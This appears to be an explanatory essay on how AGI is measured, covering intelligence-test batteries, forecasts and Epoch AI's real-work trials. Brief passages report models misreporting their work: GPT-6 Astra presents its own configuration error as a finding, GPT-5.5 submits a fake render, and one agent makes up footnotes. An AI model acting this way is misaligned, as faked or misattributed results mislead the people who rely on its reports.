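Low scores can mislead as much as high ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% on hidden games that members of the public could play, partly because the test software discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and finished Pokémon FireRed. Treating the score as a measure of general intelligence would have badly underestimated the model.

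Chollet's defence is that a narrow test can still reveal a general weakness. In 2020 language models could discuss almost any subject but could not work out a simple new rule from three examples. The puzzles were very good evidence of this weakness, which tests of knowledge did not show. They are less useful now that models solve nearly all of them, because a system that passes could still lack abilities the puzzles don't require.

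The puzzles may also reveal less about machines than about people, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Inkling and Sonnet did about equally well on the static puzzles, but only one of them could play the games.

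## Scoring AI on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure

If one kind of puzzle reveals little about an AI system's other abilities, testers can examine those abilities one by one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a task battery, a set of different tasks that testers judge together as evidence of general ability. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's more than thirty authors include Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the battery.

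This standard is much closer to what an ordinary person can do than the bet's standard, which requires a system to complete eight of ten tasks and therefore at least one prize-level feat. A system gets full marks for writing in the battery if its essays would score four out of six on the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants.

### How psychologists divide up intelligence

The ten abilities in the battery come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has shaped nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals. The model's developers relied on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

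Suppose many people take four tests. Their vocabulary scores correlate at 0.7 with their general knowledge scores, and their scores for mentally rotating shapes correlate at 0.7 with their scores for mentally folding them. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they don't rise or fall together at all.) The correlation between either word test and either shape test is only 0.3. Factor analysis would identify two broad abilities, one verbal and one visual. But all the correlations are positive, so people who do well on the word tests also tend to do better than average on the shape tests. Psychologists use the term general factor, or *g*, for what all four scores have in common.

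In this example, a single overall score would account for 57.5% of the variation in people's results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual range for real tests as 40% to 60%. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real feature of the mind or only a useful summary of test scores.

The CHC model puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering a list of words or spotting the rule behind a pattern.

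### Ten abilities, ten points each

Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% would mean AGI. These are the scores in the current version of the paper:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
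| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without hallucinating | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
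| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning includes four points for induction, which means working out a rule from examples. The testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a grid of patterns has one missing. Two points are for puzzles described in words, and two are for puzzles shown as pictures. In each format, a system gets one point for reaching the 50th percentile of human scores and both points for reaching the 90th.

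Another point for reasoning is awarded for adaptation, measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which one counts, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule later changes without warning. A system earns the point by making fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 got two points for induction and none for adaptation.

To test long-term memory storage, testers give the system some information and ask about it in a new session, after the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. They might introduce several fictional people and later ask which one is the botanist, or ask the system to repeat a limerick it was given word for word. They might also have it read a 3,000-word story and later explain the characters' motives, or check whether it still follows a user's instruction to always use the Oxford comma.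 GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would surely do better. To earn four points, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, without web search. Gemini 4's very low hallucination rates on a different test suggest that some models could now earn those points. The adaptation test resembles ARC-AGI-3, on which models now score close to 100%. Gains on these two tests alone would add five points to GPT-5's total.

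Newer systems' scores on long-term storage are harder to guess, because many of these systems now write notes and read them in later sessions. The tests require external tools to be off, so these systems might still get zero if a notes file counts as a tool. If it counts as part of the system, they might get most of the ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count it as a tool. They describe long contexts and document search as "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to make up for a weakness, and suggest that a real long-term memory might continually adjust the model's weights.

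### What a total of 90% can hide

Suppose system A has a perfect score for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage. Its total is

$$9\times10\%+0\%=90\%$$

and no improvement elsewhere can raise it. System B scores 90% on each of the ten abilities, so its total is also 90%. If you explain your company's payroll rules to A on Monday, it applies them perfectly that day, but by Wednesday you have to explain them again. B makes some mistakes on both days but remembers most of what you told it.

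Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with scores like A's would have a form of "amnesia" despite its high total, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can be generally intelligent.

Cases of severe amnesia make this question harder. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, but he still scored above average on IQ tests. It would be odd to say that he had lost his general intelligence, yet he couldn't do everything a well-educated adult can, since he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. The battery's definition of AGI covers the full range of human abilities, so a system with Molaison's memory falls well short of it.

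One response is to change the way the total combines the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. Fourati instead uses a family of averages that penalise low scores to different degrees. If $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the scores for the ten abilities, then

$$M_p=\left(\frac{s_1^p+s_2^p+\cdots+s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

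With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores matter more. At $p=0$, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The final measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

On this measure, system B still scores 90%, because all ten of its scores are 90%. System A drops to about 38%. That seems to describe the difference between them better, but the exact figure depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth. This gives GPT-5, which has a zero for memory, a geometric mean of 16%. Nobody would notice the difference between a memory score of a millionth and one of a thousandth, but using a thousandth would raise GPT-5's geometric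 mean to 31%.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5 Pro scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average (58% in the version Fourati used). This is weak support because the best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, but any that still can't store new memories can't score above about 38% on Fourati's measure.

No formula can replace the ten separate scores. The ordinary total is a reasonable way to show how far AI progressed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is much less useful as evidence that a system is general, because for that we need to know which abilities the system lost points on.

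### DeepMind's profile

Google DeepMind's framework does without a total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech, text and physical movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

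The proposal also includes problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic faculties. It doesn't count mathematics as a faculty of its own, and testers would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including the 2025 battery, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. Their tests would use private questions, and an independent organisation would check the tests and the results. A representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school would do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI system. The resulting profile would show the percentage of those people the system outperformed on each faculty.

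Comparing AI with a representative sample of people would improve on the 2025 battery. The battery uses human pass marks from elsewhere for some of its tasks, but its table of scores has no row for people, so we can't tell what a typical well-educated adult would score.

It would probably also show that few people score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, one in 11 would. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any faculty has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle in some real situations. That may be true, but it would also be true of most people. Scoring below the median on a faculty therefore doesn't show that a system is less general than a person.

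The framework also treats memory differently. Burnell and colleagues want to measure what a system can do, however it does it, including with any built-in tools, so a system that remembers by keeping notes could do well. They recognise that a system that looks up a historical date online shows that it can search, not that it remembers. As a minimum safeguard, they would give people the same tools. This is fairer than letting only the machines search, but if everyone can search, the test still doesn't measure memory.

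The three profiles in the framework describe hypothetical systems. To get more tests built, Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes, covering the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The results were due on 1 June 2026. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning a prize for executive functions with a partner. Researchers now have some new tests, but nobody seems to have published a complete profile of a real model.

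### Answering film questions without the film

Following a film is one of Marcus's oldest tests and one of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. In the 2025 battery, answering questions about a film earns one point out of 100, and remembering a film after 48 hours' worth of other experiences earns another.

The paper's appendix gives sample questions about four films. A commenter in the forum thread *A Definition of AGI* put those questions to DeepSeek without showing it the films or letting it search the web. The results were mixed:

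- *Avengers: Infinity War*: DeepSeek correctly compared a dwarf's height with two other characters' in two attempts out of three.
- *Wicked*: It failed all three times to say who took credit for making a character levitate.
- *Star Wars*: The correct answer is that the film never mentions the number in question. DeepSeek assumed that the question was about a later film in the series, then got it right once the commenter clarified.
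- *The Adventures of Mark Twain*: It correctly named Satan as the main character of a frightening scene, but three times said that he squashes a cat. It is a cow.

The commenter concluded that a model with no vision could score quite well. That somewhat overstates the result, and under the battery's rules DeepSeek would get no point, because a system that can't process the film fails automatically. But when a model that can process films answers correctly, the tester still doesn't know whether the answer came from the film or from a memorized plot summary.

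To guard against contamination, Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar but different ones, and say that getting their examples right doesn't prove that a system has the ability. Rephrasing helps if a model has memorised a question and its answer, but not if it already knows the plot of *Wicked*. The better remedy is to use the closed-book check that film researchers already use, or to test with a newly released film.

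Other parts of the battery use even more familiar material. One of its sample reading questions is Levesque's sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, and a score above 85% on WinoGrande counts as strong evidence for the point. The forum commenter also noticed that many sample questions came from American school exams from around 2014, which models have probably seen many times.

### Can any list of abilities be complete?

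Even with better questions, the test would still be open to the objection that ten abilities are too few. Deborah Raji and colleagues made the more general objection, that any list is too short, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly grouped objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

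Raji and colleagues criticised influential benchmarks that researchers treated as milestones on the way to flexible, general AI. A benchmark can include only a limited number of tasks, and somebody has to choose them. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks, but calling the benchmark "general" doesn't make them representative of all other tasks. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem of construct validity.

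The argument is convincing against defining general intelligence as passing a list of tasks, but less so against using the list as evidence of general intelligence. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand chosen at random. AI testers cannot draw a random sample of all cognitive tasks because nobody has a complete list of them, so they need some other reason to think that the tasks they chose represent the ones they left out.

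A theory of cognitive abilities could provide that reason, and Raji and colleagues wanted designers to choose tasks from such theories. The CHC model is the best-supported candidate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychologists settled on the model's structure before anyone applied it to AI. This prevents anyone from dropping abilities from the list after seeing that a new model lacks them. The same paper notes that the battery covers many areas but doesn't directly test how flexible a system is in each, because it doesn't require the system to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

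Even when a battery is based on a theory of intelligence, the total score depends on how abilities are divided and weighted. Earlier versions of the CHC model treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If the battery did the same and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%, and system A's from 90% to 94%.

### Does the human pattern hold for machines?

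Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that everyone has, because it works by comparing differences between people. Nearly all adults know that a cup still exists when someone puts it in a cupboard. A test of this would give everyone full marks, and a test on which everyone gets the same score can't correlate with anything. This matters more for machines than for people, because an AI system could lack an ability that a model of human differences leaves out. The battery includes some easy questions that would catch failures of this kind, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, but somebody has to think of each one.

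Krakauer looked for a general factor in AI by treating 39 models like people taking a set of tests. Among the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Much of this reflects progress, since newer models tend to score higher than older ones on all the tests. After Krakauer adjusted for release date, the figure was 77%. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac had found about 66%. They thought the results justified talking about artificial *achievement* rather than intelligence, because the tests mostly measured acquired knowledge.

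The general factor may be getting weaker. In scores on four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm a change.

These studies don't show that AI abilities are balanced the way human abilities are. The five benchmarks are all text tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or programming, and none requires a model to remember yesterday's conversation or recognise a tune. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, a profile psychologists would rarely see in a person, so testers still have to check each of a model's abilities.

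On-the-spot reasoning predicts people's results on many other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it may not do so for AI. They give every ability the same weight because they don't know which ones matter most. This uncertainty is a good reason not to judge an AI system by its reasoning score alone. In acknowledging it, they also admit that the theory supports their choice of abilities better for people than for machines.

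They also accept that their list isn't exhaustive, that other weights could be reasonable, and that their examples suit English speakers. They point out that the battery describes tasks rather than relying on fixed sets of questions, so testers can use the best questions available at the time. This makes the battery harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but two testers could give the same model different scores, and abilities missing from the list still go untested.

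The list is useful for finding weaknesses even if it is incomplete, because a low score on any of the ten abilities shows that a system lacks something most educated adults have. A score of 100% would be strong evidence of generality, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for a test of an ability that is not on the list.

### Why the battery leaves out physical skill

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd mentions making a sandwich as something frontier AI models still can't do. A system could score 100% on the battery without being able to make one, because Hendrycks and colleagues excluded movement and touch. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of the bet for a similar reason.

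Leaving physical skill out of the battery is sound in principle, because a person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who always knows the best shot but can't hit it. Their framework includes control of a body or a robot as part of generation, and keeps it separate from planning and reasoning. A profile can therefore show a physical weakness without lowering the other scores. If the battery gave only a single total, including physical skill would make a brilliant system without a body look less intelligent than it is.

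But the battery doesn't apply the principle consistently. It gives up to three points for how natural a system's voice sounds and how smoothly it takes part in spoken conversation. Another point depends on how quickly the system can move a mouse pointer, for example to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Stephen Hawking would have lost points on both because of his physical disability.

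## Open-ended work graded by people

The battery tests abilities one at a time, but most jobs use several at once. A wedding planner has to remember what the couple said last week, write tactful emails and notice when a supplier's price looks wrong. Some researchers give an AI system a whole piece of real work and have someone who knows that work decide whether the result is good enough. The judges of the bet will have to make similar judgments for most of the ten tasks.

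### An olympiad problem and a wedding

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts about Pokémon and interactive fiction were among ten in a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence. Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, and estimated that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. Cotra scored all ten forecasts in the August post.

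| Area | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon, or something as difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
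| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film with at least two characters | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour illustrated story game as good as the trashiest ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* | Clearly not |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

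In July, several AI systems got a perfect score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The year before, models had reached gold-medal level but had all failed the hardest problem. Yet in August there was still no known case of AI planning a wedding from start to finish, and Cotra was sure that news of the first one would have spread.

Most people would find planning the wedding far easier than solving the olympiad problem. But an olympiad problem includes all the information needed to solve it, while a wedding planner has to get much of it from other people. The caterer may not reply, the couple may disagree about the budget, and two guests may not be on speaking terms. Few of these steps are hard, but an early mistake can ruin later ones, and the couple can't start again if the venue turns out to be too small. Cotra expected AI agents' weak reliability and judgement to cause the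 most trouble.

The lack of examples doesn't prove that AI can't do these tasks. Cotra thought the birthday party should already be easy, since AI could apparently do every part of it. Perhaps an agent could organise one if somebody built an elaborate scaffold and paid for a lot of computing, but few parents would go to that trouble. In January Cotra had imagined a computing budget about equal to what a person would charge for the same job.

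### How firm is the August score?

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The January probabilities imply that five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of the year, because

$$5\times0.8+5\times0.2=5$$

About 60% of the forecast period had passed by mid-August, so a steady pace would have meant three completed tasks. AI had clearly completed two, which is behind that pace. The story game, which it probably completed, and the mathematics paper were doubtful. If both count, AI had completed four tasks, a third ahead of pace.

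The paper is a doubtful case. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write it up. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considered the forecast beaten in spirit. The standard in the Slay the Spire forecast also shifted a little, from a top player in January to a top player with 50 hours of practice in August, which is presumably lower. A benchmark with a fixed scoring rule leaves less room for such reinterpretation.

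Cotra also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. They disagreed about the birthday party as well. Fable answered that it had probably happened without publicity, and Sol answered that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. This seems a reasonable way to search for evidence as long as a person looks at what the models find, as Cotra did with the films.

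A more basic problem is that Cotra chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and acknowledged that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. "Solve problem 6" is a complete instruction, but a real planner gets many jobs like "sort out the seating", where much of the work is finding out what result is wanted. Progress on the ten tasks therefore probably overstates progress on ordinary work.

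### Testing AI on one's own job

Epoch AI, the research group behind MirrorCode and the board-game test, avoids this bias by using tasks that its staff have to do anyway. The idea comes from its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which researcher Anson Ho tried to have AI do three pieces of his own work.

Ho was dissatisfied with GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but AI's effect on the economy remained muted. He blamed the need for quick automatic scoring, which leads designers to choose tidy tasks with clear endings. He proposed trading some rigour for realism.

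He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, using the agents available in February 2026:

- **Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters.** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's.
- **Write an article about a forecasting survey.** Claude Opus 4.5's first draft left out some of the survey questions and explained results with claims it didn't support. After two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, Ho still felt he would be better off starting again.
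- **Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.** Claude struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of the sites, then made up the footnotes.

Ho gave AI an even chance of building the website on its first try by late 2027, moving the article by mid-2028, and writing one he would be happy with by about the end of 2028. He found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected AI to take longer to learn to do it. Moving the article was "boring grunt work" that took him about two hours.

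For his second task, Ho asked Claude to write an article he had already published, so the model might have been able to find his version. Any test based on past work can have this flaw, which would have made success hard to interpret but makes the failure more striking.

### Eleven tasks, then a second round

By October, Epoch AI had turned this into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models were each given about as much background as a new employee would get, plus their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

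Graders marked the work against a rubric of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to AI.

Someone finishing work that scored 65% may have more than 35% of it left to do, because the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it.

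The newer models in the November round did no better by that standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models by hand, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

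Two models with about the same benchmark results were 17 points apart on real work. OpenAI's model had also risen on the index since October, but its average on Epoch AI's tasks had not. Both facts suggest that the index doesn't measure something that matters at work. But the tasks come from one small research organisation, and another set can reverse the models' order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

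### What went wrong

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra made the models' most revealing mistake while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities, whereas a careful researcher who saw that many blank answers would have suspected the set-up first.

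When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it crammed so much into the chart that the point was hard to see, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. Epoch AI's own designer produced a clean, simple chart. A designer can learn from examples what finished charts look like without learning what to leave out.

In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness helps to explain the others, because a model that can't tell that its first draft is worse has no basis for revising it.

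Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

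### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Customers can also judge open-ended work. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI, proposed what he called a modern Turing test. The AI would start with $100,000 and be told to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", as quoted by Analytics India Magazine. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* reports that it would have to find a business opportunity, draw up a product design and find a manufacturer. By January 2026 Suleyman was specifying that the AI must make the money legally, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

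Suleyman wanted to detect what he called artificial capable intelligence, meaning programs that can set goals and achieve complex ones with little human help. He considered this a more useful near-term target than AGI.

Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail this test and suggested that a simple spreadsheet script studying mutual funds might do rather well. The first point is right, and readers made the same complaint about the bet's prize-level tasks. The second is weaker because the test has a time limit, and at 10% a year, $100,000 takes about 24 years to become $1 million.

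Luck is a more serious problem than patient investing. An AI could put the whole $100,000 on a single fair bet that pays ten times the stake, and it would pass 10% of the time. No system of fair bets can do better. On average such bets neither gain nor lose money, so if *p* is the chance of finishing with $1 million, then

$$p\times\$1{,}000{,}000\le\$100{,}000$$

and *p* is at most 10%. One success in ten is a poor result for a single company, but if 20 companies tried it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%. The winner would probably hold a press conference. Requiring three successes in a row would cut a gambler's chance to one in a thousand, at a cost of up to $300,000 in stakes.

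The test also can't be repeated under the same conditions. If an AI makes a large profit selling a new kind of lamp, the next AI tested enters a market where that lamp is already sold. Once many sellers use equally good AI, competition may leave none of them with a tenfold profit, so a plan that would have passed in 2026 could fail in 2028.

Trials of AI-run businesses have been on a much smaller scale. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, now a very old model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and lost money. More recently, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists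 this among several ambitious requests. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

The office shop is useful as a test because Anthropic recorded what the model did. The record showed that the model sold cubes below cost, which was plainly its own mistake, whereas a loss alone could have come from bad luck or a bad location. Anyone who runs Suleyman's test should keep the same kind of record, so that a judge could give credit for a sound business that made only $300,000 and withhold it from one that made its money on a lucky bet.

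### What human graders add, and what they cost

Open-ended work is harder to game than a benchmark because a developer can't store the answers or write code that satisfies a fixed set of checks. A system can still produce work that wins the grader's approval without being good. Ho thought Claude's article looked fine on the surface and noticed its faults only when he read it closely, so a busier editor might have accepted it.

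Sometimes a grader needs special tools to notice a problem. In the Center for AI Safety's tests of AI on freelance work, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake render for a 3D graphics project. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that a grader could catch the fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes. An AI judge that can't reliably use the software will miss it. The automated grader for GDPval does better, but it still agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with one another. Models in Hong's study preferred their own work, which is another reason to keep people involved.

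Expert attention is expensive, so these tests are small. A model that met Epoch AI's standard on one task in ten would still fail all 11 tasks in about 31% of trials:

$$0.9^{11}\approx0.31$$

A result of "none on any task" therefore doesn't rule out that a model could do an occasional task well enough. The averages are uncertain too. If a model's scores typically varied by 20 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points. A gap of 17 points between two models would probably be real, but a gap of 5 could easily come from the choice of tasks.

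Different graders might also set different passing standards. Epoch AI wrote the tasks, set the standard and marked the work. That makes sense for testing whether it can hand over its own jobs, but another employer might have accepted Fable's 82%. Such results would be easier to trust if outside graders marked some of the same work and if employees' work were mixed in with the names removed.

Those employees should work under the same conditions as the models. Ho wrote that he usually gets plenty of helpful comments on his drafts, while the models in the October round had one attempt and no feedback. If new employees' first drafts met 85% of the requirements on average, Fable's 82% would look much better than it does against a standard of 100%.

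Scores from different years are also hard to compare. The organisation's standards may rise as its staff get used to good AI work, and Epoch AI removes tasks once AI can do them. This keeps the test difficult but holds down the average, so a steady score could hide progress. The simplest remedy is to list the retired tasks separately and report how many there are.

### Understanding or only usefulness?

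Suleyman complained that the Turing test "doesn't tell us anything about what the system can do or understand", as Fortune (2023) reported. His own test addresses only what a system can do. In a column quoted in Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*, he wrote that the aim was not to find out "whether the machine is intelligent as such" but whether it could have a meaningful impact.

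A system can do useful work without understanding it, or understand the work and still do it badly. Ordinary software has drawn charts for decades without understanding them, so Fable 5.1's success with basic charts shows little about its comprehension. An agent that puts footnotes in the wrong place may still understand the article perfectly well, just as many brilliant people would organize a wedding badly.

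Some kinds of work are much better evidence of understanding than others. Interpreting an experiment requires a system to connect what it did with what happened and consider what else could have caused the result. This is close to using knowledge in a new situation, which is what understanding means in this debate. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its pilot experiment is therefore more worrying than Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, although the two models had the same average score. The misreading doesn't prove that Astra understood nothing, because human researchers also mistake faulty equipment for discoveries.

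A grader could find out more by having a supervisor explain the mistake and then assign the model a second experiment with a different hidden fault, such as a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong when they contain a comma. A model that had learned only to raise the output limit would report another false discovery, while one that had understood the first mistake would look at some of the answers marked wrong before drawing a conclusion.
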